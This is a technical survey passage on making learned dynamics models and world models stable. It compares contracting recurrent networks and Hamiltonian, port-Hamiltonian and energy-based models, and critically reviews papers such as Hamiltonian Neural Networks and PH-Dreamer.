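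The idea of smoothing the value network came from an experiment on a simulated humanoid. Policies trained with seven probabilistic models received much more reward than policies trained with one deterministic model, although the models' prediction errors were similar. The main difference was in the value network, which had a much smaller Lipschitz constant when trained with the seven models. The researchers then smoothed the value network directly, either by spectral normalisation or by training it against small worst-case changes to the state. They report that a single deterministic model with this smoothing outperformed the ensembles on five simulated robot tasks and used less computation.

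### When the constraint helps

Stability can also make a network easier to train. Linsley, Ashok and colleagues (2020), in *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models*, trained networks that process one image repeatedly. In their test, Pathfinder, the network must trace a dashed curve from a white dot through clutter. Standard training stores every processing step, and their graphics card had room for only six. The resulting network scored 0.98 for overlap with the correct curve, where 1 is perfect, but its output deteriorated badly if it kept running to step 40.

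A cheaper method needs only the resting state $h^* = F(x, h^*, w)$, where $x$ is the image and $w$ the weights. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{\partial h^*}{\partial w} = (I - J)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial w},$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian with respect to $h$ at the resting state. Memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps, but the network has to settle. Without a constraint, this method scored at most 0.71. Linsley and colleagues then added a penalty on any column of $J$ whose entries sum to more than 0.9, and the score rose to 0.95 with about half the memory of standard training. With 80 steps, it exceeded 0.90 on longer curves too, where standard training did poorly.

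Under standard training, the penalty left the score at 0.98 but made the network better at tracing curves longer than those in its training data. The penalty acts only near the resting state, and it doesn't guarantee contraction even there. As printed, it is zero for the matrix with rows $(1.5, -1.5)$ and $(-1.5, 1.5)$, because both columns sum to zero, even though this matrix triples the vector $(1, -1)$.

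The benefit was much smaller on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. At labelling every pixel, a feed-forward network scored 39.4 out of 100, an unconstrained recurrent one 41.5 and the constrained one 41.63. Almost all of the gain therefore came from recurrence. The constrained network did use less memory, 12 gigabytes compared with nearly 17 for five steps of the unconstrained one. These tasks suit contraction because the image doesn't change and the network has to settle on one answer. Linsley and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to cycles, chaotic attractors or control.

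### The methods compared

The table lists the guarantees and drawbacks of each family of methods. The timings come from the separate tests described earlier, which ran on different hardware.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Behaviour excluded | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov projection with a global equilibrium | Every trajectory converges to the equilibrium | Known equilibrium; small enough integration steps | Other equilibria, cycles, chaos | A second network and its gradient at every step |
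| Stable linear recurrence | Bounded inputs give a bounded state | No feedback from output to input; a shared norm if transitions change | Growth and permanent memory in the recurrence | Almost none |
| Contracting network | Rollouts with the same inputs converge | Inputs don't depend on the model's outputs | Several resting states, self-sustained cycles, chaos | 283 microseconds a step for an implicit network, 12.6 for an explicit one |
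| Absorbing set | Every rollout enters a bounded region | The real system stays bounded | Unlimited growth or drift | A small correction at each step |
| Random model with bounded energy | Bounded average squared norm; one long-run distribution | Bounded forcing; accurate integration | Separate regimes that never switch | 50 to 1,600 solver steps per prediction |
| Penalties, noise and longer training rollouts | None | Training samples resemble later states | None strictly, but real expansion may be damped | Extra training; some methods also correct the rollout |
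| Policy with limited gain | Bounded amplification of disturbances | A stable machine of known gain; product of gains below one | Strong or abrupt feedback | Little when running |
| Youla policy | Bounded closed loop for any weights | An exact model and a stabilising controller | None for linear systems | 0.58 milliseconds per command on a drone |
| Solver-checked certificate | Convergence from a proved region, if a separate argument covers the centre | Correct equations and solver | None by design | Minutes for two state variables; exponential growth with dimension in the worst case |

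## Do energy arguments hold for systems that have no physical energy?

Many of the methods above borrow an idea from physics. A damped pendulum comes to rest because friction drains its energy, and these methods apply the same reasoning to a model whose "energy" falls. Web pages, markets and the latent states of video models have no physical energy, so whether the reasoning holds for them depends on what "energy" means. Researchers use the word for at least four different things.

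### Four meanings of "energy"

Physical energy is a quantity that engineers can measure. What a machine loses, its surroundings gain.

A learned Hamiltonian is a network that maps positions and momenta to a single number. The model computes the motion from the derivatives of this function. Training may bring its output close to the physical energy, but does not guarantee that the two match.

A Lyapunov function is any function that meets the conditions in the first section, so it doesn't have to be the physical energy, even in a system that has one. For example, a room that warms from 15 degrees to its resting temperature of 20 gains thermal energy, while the Lyapunov function $(T-20)^2$ falls from 25 to zero.

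An energy-based model uses a network to assign each configuration a score, which is low when the parts fit together. In a latent world model, the score can be the squared distance between the predicted next state and the encoding of the next observation. A low score doesn't imply a bounded state. Suppose a model predicts $z(t+1) = 1.2z(t)$ and scores each step by $\|z(t+1) - 1.2z(t)\|^2$. Every step of its rollout gets the lowest possible score, zero, while the state diverges.

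### The physical argument

A machine's state stays bounded if the machine can't create energy, only a limited amount flows in, and all states below any given energy lie in a bounded region. If the energy starts at $E(0)$ and at most $W$ ever flows in, the energy never exceeds $E(0) + W$, so the state stays within a bounded region.

The second premise concerns the total energy inflow, so limiting only the rate is not enough. A 1-kilogram block that starts at rest on a frictionless table and receives 1 watt has a speed of $\sqrt{2t}$ metres per second after $t$ seconds, which reaches 100 metres per second after 5,000 seconds. Friction can bound the speed if the losses grow with the energy. A friction force of $0.1v$ removes $0.2E$ watts, so the energy levels off at 5 joules and the speed at about 3.2 metres per second.

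The block also violates the third premise, because its energy depends on its speed but not on its position. It can slide forever at constant energy. Conservation fails more dramatically for the system $\dot q = p$, $\dot p = q$, where

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{p^2 - q^2}{2} = p\dot p - q\dot q = pq - qp = 0.$$

If the system starts at $q = 1$ and $p = 0$, this quantity stays at $-\tfrac12$ while $q$ grows to about 11,000 in 10 units of time. In suitable units, these equations describe a pendulum just starting to fall from its upright position.

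Adding damping doesn't stabilise this system. With $\dot p = q - 0.5p$, the same quantity changes at the rate $-0.5p^2$, so it never rises, but the state still grows roughly as $e^{0.78t}$. The quantity has no lower bound, so it can keep falling as the state grows. Lyapunov's conditions exclude this case by requiring $V$ to be positive away from the equilibrium.

### Hamiltonian networks

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, train a network $H(q, p)$ and compute the motion from Hamilton's equations,

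$$\dot q = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \dot p = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

The loss compares these slopes with the recorded rates of change. For any weights, the model conserves its own $H$, because

$$\dot H = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0.$$

As with other continuous-time guarantees, the numerical integrator adds its own error.

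Greydanus and colleagues first tested their model on a mass on a spring and a frictionless pendulum, each with 25 training trajectories of 30 noisy observations. It fitted the recorded rates of change about as well as an ordinary network but kept the true energy much steadier in rollouts. With two bodies orbiting each other, its squared energy error was several orders of magnitude lower, and the ordinary network's predictions had diverged completely from the true orbit after one lap. On data from a real pendulum, the model wrongly kept the energy roughly constant as friction slowly drained it, because the model's equations cannot represent friction.

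A Hamiltonian network also cannot have an absorbing set. Hamilton's equations preserve volume in the space of positions and momenta, so a set of starting states keeps the same volume as it evolves. An absorbing set would eventually have to contain every ball of starting states, including balls with a larger volume than its own, which can't fit inside it. Volume preservation also means that errors can't shrink in all directions.

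A Hamiltonian neural network's rollouts can still stay bounded if its level sets, the sets of states with equal $H$, are bounded, but the basic construction doesn't ensure this. Greydanus and colleagues used tanh activations, which keep $H$ within fixed limits. Such a function can't keep rising in every direction, so some of its level sets are unbounded. Adding a small multiple of $\|q\|^2 + \|p\|^2$ to $H$ would make them all bounded.

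They also trained a latent version on images of a pendulum. An encoder compressed two successive frames into two numbers, and an extra loss pushed the second number towards the rate of change of the first, since Hamilton's equations need a position and a matching momentum. The latent model stayed close to the true motion for hundreds of frames, while an ordinary latent model quickly lost energy. As printed, the extra loss makes the second number the negative of the change in the first. A perfectly trained model would learn a scaled version of the pendulum's energy with the sign reversed, and still produce the right motion.

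### Which energy the networks conserve

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, investigated why Hamiltonian networks predict well. They used frictionless simulated pendulums with several links or springs, and rollouts 20 times as long as the training sequences. Hamiltonian networks had lower rollout errors than unconstrained networks that output rates of change. But when a Hamiltonian network and an unconstrained one had the same rollout error, they violated conservation of the true energy by about the same amount. The Hamiltonian network conserves the learned $\hat H$, which need not equal the true $H$.

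A bound in the paper applies to both kinds of model. If the predicted velocity is off by at most $\delta$, the true energy of the rollout changes at a rate of at most $\delta\,\|\nabla H\|$, because the correct part of the velocity leaves $H$ unchanged. The energy error therefore grows at most linearly in time, even in a chaotic system where the position error grows exponentially.

The Hamiltonian form gives a better bound on the energy error if the rollout stays in a bounded region. Gruver and colleagues argue that it doesn't, since two functions can have similar slopes and very different values. But suppose the slopes of $\hat H$ and $H$ differ by at most $\delta$ throughout a convex region of width $D$. Then $\hat H - H$ varies by at most $\delta D$, and because the model conserves $\hat H$, the true energy can't change by more than $\delta D$, however long the rollout. With $\delta =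 0.01$ and $D = 10$, the limit is 0.1. The general bound, with slopes of up to 5, allows an error of 50 after 1,000 units of time. The better bound requires accurate slopes everywhere in the region, including between the training trajectories. In the experiments, the energy error kept growing for both kinds of model, so the trained networks didn't show this benefit over the times tested.

To test the Hamiltonian structure separately, Gruver and colleagues trained unconstrained networks with a penalty for departing from it. A velocity field $F$ comes from some Hamiltonian exactly when $J$ times the Jacobian of $F$ is symmetric, where $J$ is the matrix that swaps positions and momenta and reverses the sign of one of them. They therefore penalized any asymmetry in this product. Even at the best penalty weight, the effect on long rollouts was negligible.

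Most of the gain came from a simpler assumption: in a mechanical system, the rate of change of position is the velocity, so the network only has to learn the acceleration. Many Hamiltonian networks include this second-order structure implicitly, by splitting $H$ into a kinetic part that is quadratic in the momentum and a potential part that depends only on position. Unconstrained networks performed nearly as well as Hamiltonian ones when Gruver and colleagues gave them the same structure. A gap remained for pendulums described by joint angles, where the energy is a much simpler function than the accelerations derived from it, but it disappeared for spring pendulums in Cartesian coordinates. On a magnetic pendulum and a spinning rotor, however, the plain unconstrained network did best.

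Simulated robots with motors and ground contact were harder for Hamiltonian networks. Gruver and colleagues trained on 40,000 three-step sequences per robot and tested on 200-step sequences. The Hamiltonian networks did worse than unconstrained ones on every robot and fit even the training data poorly, while second-order networks did best. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*, a survey by Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026), notes that stronger physical assumptions can improve generalisation but make it harder to represent behaviour that departs from them.

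A more recent test supports part of this account. In *Improving Hamiltonian Learning Through Local Energy Decomposition*, Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026) point out that the error in a Hamiltonian network's velocities equals the slope of the error in its energy, so even a tiny ripple in the energy can matter. In one test system, a chain of masses, they add a term $\tfrac{0.5}{k}(1 - \cos ks)$ to the energy of each spring, where $s$ is the spring's stretch. With $k = 50$, the term never exceeds 0.02, but it adds a force of up to 0.5. Networks learn such fine detail badly, as in the weather models.

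Their model builds the energy from small networks that each take only neighbouring parts of the system as input. On six systems that conserve energy, its rollouts were more accurate than those of other structure-preserving models. When they removed components one at a time, locality and the split into kinetic and potential energy mattered most. That result fits Gruver and colleagues' explanation, but the comparison with other structure-preserving models doesn't show whether an unconstrained second-order network would have done as well.

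### Friction, inputs and noise

Port-Hamiltonian models add losses and inputs. Di Persio, Ehrhardt and Outaleb (2026), in *Stochastic Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, give the standard form,

$$\dot x = \big(J(x) - R(x)\big)\nabla H(x) + G(x)u, \qquad y = G(x)^{\top}\nabla H(x),$$

where $J$ is skew-symmetric and moves energy around inside the system, $R$ has no negative eigenvalues and removes energy, and $G$ determines how the input acts. The pair $u$ and $y$ is called a port. Multiplying the first equation by $\nabla H^{\top}$ makes the $J$ term vanish and leaves

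$$\dot H = u^{\top}y - \nabla H^{\top}R\,\nabla H \le u^{\top}y.$$

The model is passive if $H$ has a lower bound, because its stored energy never rises faster than the supply rate $u^{\top}y$. Networks can learn $J$, $R$, $G$ and $H$ so that the model is passive for any weights, by building $J$ and $R$ like the two parts of the stable generator for linear recurrences.

A passive system's state can grow without bound even when its inputs are bounded, as the system $\dot x = u$ in the first section showed. For the state to stay bounded, the losses have to outgrow the supply, as with the block.

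Random noise can also break passivity, because it can add energy on average even with no input. This is why the random model for Lorenz-96 needed its shrinking term. Di Persio and colleagues therefore distinguish strong passivity, which holds on every random path, from weak passivity, which holds on average. They prove weak passivity only under the extra condition that the losses outweigh the noise.

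### Connecting a model to its surroundings

Engineers value passivity because it survives connection. Take two passive systems with storage functions $V_1$ and $V_2$, and connect them so that $u_1 = d - y_2$ and $u_2 = y_1$, where $d$ is an outside input. Adding their balances gives

$$\dot V_1 + \dot V_2 \le (d - y_2)^{\top}y_1 + y_1^{\top}y_2 = d^{\top}y_1.$$

When two passive systems are connected so that the energy one gives out is exactly what the other takes in, the combination is also passive. Unlike the small-gain condition, this rule doesn't limit how strongly either system reacts. If a robot arm and its controller are passive at the hand, the hand can press against any passive object, stiff or soft, and the contact won't generate energy.

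This works only if the ports match. Force and velocity match because their product is the power that passes from one body to the other. Many walking policies instead send target angles and read joint angles, whose product is not power. In a port-Hamiltonian world model, the matching output is $G^{\top}\nabla H$, but the policy usually reads the whole latent state. For a software agent, the action may be a mouse click and the observation a page of text. A designer can turn both into vectors and multiply them, but nothing then guarantees that the amount one side gives out equals the amount the other receives.

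A passive model guarantees a stable combined system only if the environment is also passive. For example, the system $\dot x = u$ with output $y = x$ is passive, but if the environment feeds back $u = 0.1y$, it keeps supplying energy and the state grows as $e^{0.1t}$. Delay can also cause growth. With $u(t) = -y(t-2)$, the environment pushes against an earlier state, and the oscillations grow. A wall or a spring can't behave like this, because physics limits the energy it can return. A person pushing a robot can keep adding energy, and no physical law prevents a user or a program from amplifying what it receives. If clients resend every failed request, for instance, an overloaded server receives more requests as more of them fail.

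### Energy in latent coordinates

In a latent model, the natural candidate for an energy is the squared norm $\|z\|^2$, but whether it falls depends on the units of the latent variables. Consider

$$z(t+1) = Az(t), \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of $A$ are 0.5, so every state converges to zero. Yet $A$ takes $(0, 1)$ to $(2, 0.5)$, which raises the squared norm from 1 to 4.25. If we treat the squared norm as energy, the model appears to create energy. If we measure the second coordinate in units ten times smaller, the 2 in the matrix becomes 0.2 and the matrix shortens every vector by at least 39%. The same system then appears to lose energy at every step. In a latent world model, the encoder can make this change and the decoder can undo it without altering the predicted images.

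The training data can give the squared norm a statistical meaning. Suppose the encoder gives the latent states an identity covariance, as SIGReg encourages, and the data come from a linear system with matrix $A$ that has reached its long-run distribution, with fresh noise added at each step. Multiplying the states by $A$ changes their covariance to $AA^{\top}$, and adding the noise must bring it back to the identity, so $A$ can't lengthen any vector. $\|z\|^2$ then measures how unusual a state is in the data, and without noise it never rises. However, if the data were collected using a controller that reacts to the state, this result applies to the system and controller together, and the system alone may still be unstable.

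Choosing a better function than the squared norm is always possible for a stable system. For the matrix above, let

$$V(z) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\|A^kz\|^2.$$

The sum is finite because the powers of $A$ shrink, and shifting it by one step gives $V(Az) = V(z) - \|z\|^2$. Starting from $(0, 1)$, the first step lowers $V$ from 13.2 to 12.2 even though it quadruples the squared norm. Similar constructions exist for nonlinear systems. Saying that a stable system "has an energy" that falls therefore adds no evidence that it is stable.

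The port-Hamiltonian form is no more informative. Take any system $\dot x = f(x)$ with a differentiable Lyapunov function $V$, and write $g$ for $\nabla V$. Wherever $g$ is not zero, setting

$$J = \frac{f g^{\top} - g f^{\top}}{\|g\|^2}, \qquad R = -\frac{g^{\top}f}{\|g\|^4}\,g g^{\top}$$

gives $f = (J - R)\nabla V$, with $J$ skew-symmetric and $R$ free of negative eigenvalues because $g^{\top}f \le 0$. A model of a room's temperature or a company's stock levels can have this form as easily as a model of a machine. A good port-Hamiltonian fit is therefore not evidence that $H$ is a physical quantity.

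### What a mathematical energy does guarantee

None of this weakens Lyapunov's proof, which never mentions joules. Suppose a model's latent state satisfies

$$V(z(t+1)) \le 0.9\,V(z(t)) + 1, \qquad V(z) \ge \|z\|^2,$$

for every state and every action. Repeating the first inequality brings the limit on $V$ down to 10, so the norm of $z$ ends up no higher than about 3.2. The coordinates don't matter, since one valid $V$ in any coordinates is enough. Nor does the guarantee need a port or a passive user. The actions may come from a hostile program or from a planner searching for the model's weaknesses, and the rollout still stays bounded.

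For software environments, such a bound is more useful than passivity, and designers know how to build it in. It also avoids the objection that every stable system has a Lyapunov function, which applies to finding an energy for a model that is already stable. Choosing $V$ first and restricting the model to satisfy the inequality makes the model stable, whatever $V$ represents. The same reasoning supports part of the case for Hamiltonian networks. If every level set of the learned $\hat H$ is bounded, conserving $\hat H$ bounds the rollout even where $\hat H$ is a poor estimate of the true energy.

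The mathematical version proves something about the model but not about the real system. An engineer can trust the premises about a pendulum even at angles that nobody has recorded, because conservation of energy holds there too. The inequality for $V$ is a modelling choice, so it isn't evidence of how a web server or a market behaves in unrecorded states. For instance, a server's count of processed orders rises by one with every order and never falls. A model with a bounded state and a continuous decoder can only output counts up to some limit, so it must eventually get the count wrong. A real system can also diverge along an unstable mode that the encoder dropped, even if its latent state stays bounded.

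Other known limits can take the place of physical energy. If a program refuses new requests once its queue holds 1,000, the queue can't grow past that whatever users do, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the code. The refusal rule establishes the bound, so calling the queue's length an energy adds no evidence.

### An energy model with an absorbing ball

The closest test of a purely mathematical energy is the work of Betteti and Laurenti (2026), in *Hybrid Energy-Based Models for Physical AI*. They start from a class of networks in which the state moves as

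$$\dot x = -x + W\Psi(x),$$

with symmetric weights $W$ and an activation $\Psi$. A function $E$ computed from the weights never rises along the trajectories. But a falling $E$ does not bound the state. With a single neuron, $W = 2$ and $\Psi(x) = x$, the motion is $\dot x = x$ and the energy is $E = -\tfrac12x^2$, so the state goes to infinity while the energy falls forever.

Betteti and Laurenti show that $E$ rises in every direction if the activation grows more slowly than its input. They also claim the converse, but $E$ can rise in every direction when the activation grows linearly too. With $W = 0.5$ in the same example, $E = \tfrac14x^2$ and the state returns to zero.

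The paper allows other activations by letting only the first layer change over time and computing the hidden layers directly from it. If the activation of the first hidden layer is bounded, the equation becomes $\dot x = -x + N(x)$ with $\|N(x)\| \le r$ for some $r$. The squared norm then obeys the inequality derived for Lorenz-96, with $r$ in place of $F\sqrt d$, so every trajectory approaches the ball of radius $r$. The proof also needs the activation to have a bounded slope. The paper infers this from the bounded output, which is not valid in general, but the softmax used in the experiments does have a bounded slope.

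This bound doesn't depend on the energy, since the same ball would attract every trajectory if any network with bounded output replaced $N$. The energy does prevent the state from cycling, because the state moves downhill on $E$ until it comes to rest. The extension to port-Hamiltonian models multiplies the velocity by a matrix that bends the downhill path, but $E$ still falls. The radius grows by the ratio of the matrix's largest stretch to its smallest inward pull.

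The two test systems were abstract landscapes in the plane, one with several valleys and one with a ring of resting points. Betteti and Laurenti trained the model on 1,600 trajectories per system and tested it on 400. The test losses were 0.002 and 0.042, and the learned landscapes had the right shape. Both test systems were built from a potential, so they already had the structure that the model assumes. The model does not yet take actions as input.

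The exact radius was intractable to compute, so it was estimated from states in the training square. The estimate is lower than the guaranteed radius, so it can't serve as a bound on where trajectories end up. For the first system, a valid bound is easy to find before the matrix is applied. Its model has one softmax layer, so $N(x)$ is a weighted average of the columns of a weight matrix, and its norm can't exceed that of the longest column.

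### Port-Hamiltonian world models

*PH-Dreamer* (Luan and Shi, 2026) adds physical structure to an agent that learns from images and plans in a latent space. The method projects part of the agent's recurrent state into a smaller space and trains a port-Hamiltonian model to predict how the projection changes. A separate network estimates the robot's energy from its joint positions, and the method penalizes the policy for actions that change this estimate sharply.

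Over six simulated control tasks, the average return was 789.2, compared with 762.5 for R2Dreamer, the agent it builds on. Each figure uses the best of several runs, and about 60% of the total gain came from one task, in which a two-legged "cheetah" runs. Luan and Shi also report that imagined rewards matched real ones more closely than R2Dreamer's did, with an average gap of 50 points instead of 60. DreamerV3 had a smaller average gap than both, at 46 points.

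The table shows what each part contributed to energy use and to jerk, the abruptness of changes in acceleration. Lower is better for both.

| Version | Energy use | Jerk |
|---|---|---|
| R2Dreamer | 122.10 | 44.05 |
| With the port-Hamiltonian latent model only | 121.84 | 43.63 |
| With the energy estimate and penalty only | 117.52 | 40.19 |
| With both | 112.58 | 39.92 |

The full method used 7.8% less energy and had 9.4% less jerk. The energy estimate and penalty alone, which need no claim about the latent dynamics, achieved almost all of the reduction in jerk but just under half of the energy saving. The port-Hamiltonian latent model did almost nothing by itself. The paper describes it as a "shadow" of the real transition, and its training signal does not reach the recurrent state, so as described it can't make the agent's rollouts satisfy an energy balance. Combining the model with the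 penalty lowered energy use by a further 4%, but the table gives no spread between runs, so some of that could be due to chance.

The reported reduction of 4.18 to 8.41% in "phase volume" also depends on the choice of coordinates. The percentages are changes in the logarithm of the volume that the projected states fill. For the running cheetah, this logarithm fell by about 1.05. If it is a natural logarithm, shrinking each of ten coordinates by 10% would lower it by the same amount without changing the dynamics. Luan and Shi state that their constraints don't guarantee closed-loop behaviour and that the energy estimate relies on signals from the simulator.

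Cui and Ma (2026), in *Physically Native World Models*, propose making the port-Hamiltonian equation the latent transition itself. Theirs is a position paper without experiments. Real scenes include collisions and other effects that the equation can't express, so they add a free term:

$$\dot z = (J - R)\nabla H + Ga + \varepsilon(z, a).$$

A penalty on $\|\varepsilon\|^2$ is meant to keep this term small, but even a small term can remove the guarantee. With $H = \tfrac12\|z\|^2$, $R = 0.1I$ and no action, the state shrinks. Adding $\varepsilon = 0.2z$ makes it grow as $e^{0.1t}$, although the penalty at $\|z\| = 1$ is only 0.04. A hard limit would work better, because if $\|\varepsilon\|$ can never exceed $e$, every trajectory without actions in this example approaches a ball of radius $10e$.

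Cui and Ma acknowledge that positions and momenta are hard to infer from images and that handling contact and soft objects requires further extensions. They also say that lower reconstruction error or higher reward would not be enough to show that such models are valuable.

### An energy that a world model learned by itself

*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) looked for an energy in an ordinary world model instead of imposing one. It trained DreamerV3 on 204 short videos of a frictionless pendulum, without actions or physical labels, then searched polynomials of 12 latent coordinates for a quantity that stays constant within each video but differs between videos. In three trained models, this quantity had a correlation of 0.967 to 0.975 with the pendulum's energy.

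A high correlation alone is weak evidence, since the same search in six untrained networks gave correlations from 0.17 to 0.91. Energy is essentially the only conserved quantity for a frictionless pendulum, so any latent state that retains the angle and velocity can yield it. A comparison with damped pendulums is more convincing. In models trained on those, the search found no conserved quantity and the correlation with energy was below 0.1, so the search doesn't produce a conservation law when the training data lack one.

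In free rollouts, the learned quantity drifted. Bao corrected this by moving the latent state part of the way back towards its starting level at each step:

$$z \leftarrow z - \alpha\,\big(C(z) - C_0\big)\frac{\nabla C(z)}{\|\nabla C(z)\|^2},$$

where $C$ is the learned quantity and $C_0$ its value at the start. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the image error over 50 steps fell by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three models. Holding random polynomials constant instead raised the error by a median of 53.9%, so the choice of quantity matters. On one of the three models, though, 7 of 20 random polynomials also lowered the error, and the best lowered it by 21.9%. Bao has no explanation for this. He also fitted $C$ and tested the correction on the same 52 videos, so the improvement on new videos could be smaller.

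A gain of about 3% is modest for a correction based on the right physical quantity. One reason may be that energy determines the size of the pendulum's swing but not its position within the swing, so a rollout with the correct energy can still run ahead of the true motion or fall behind it. The correction also doesn't guarantee that rollouts stay bounded, because a polynomial can have level sets that extend to infinity.
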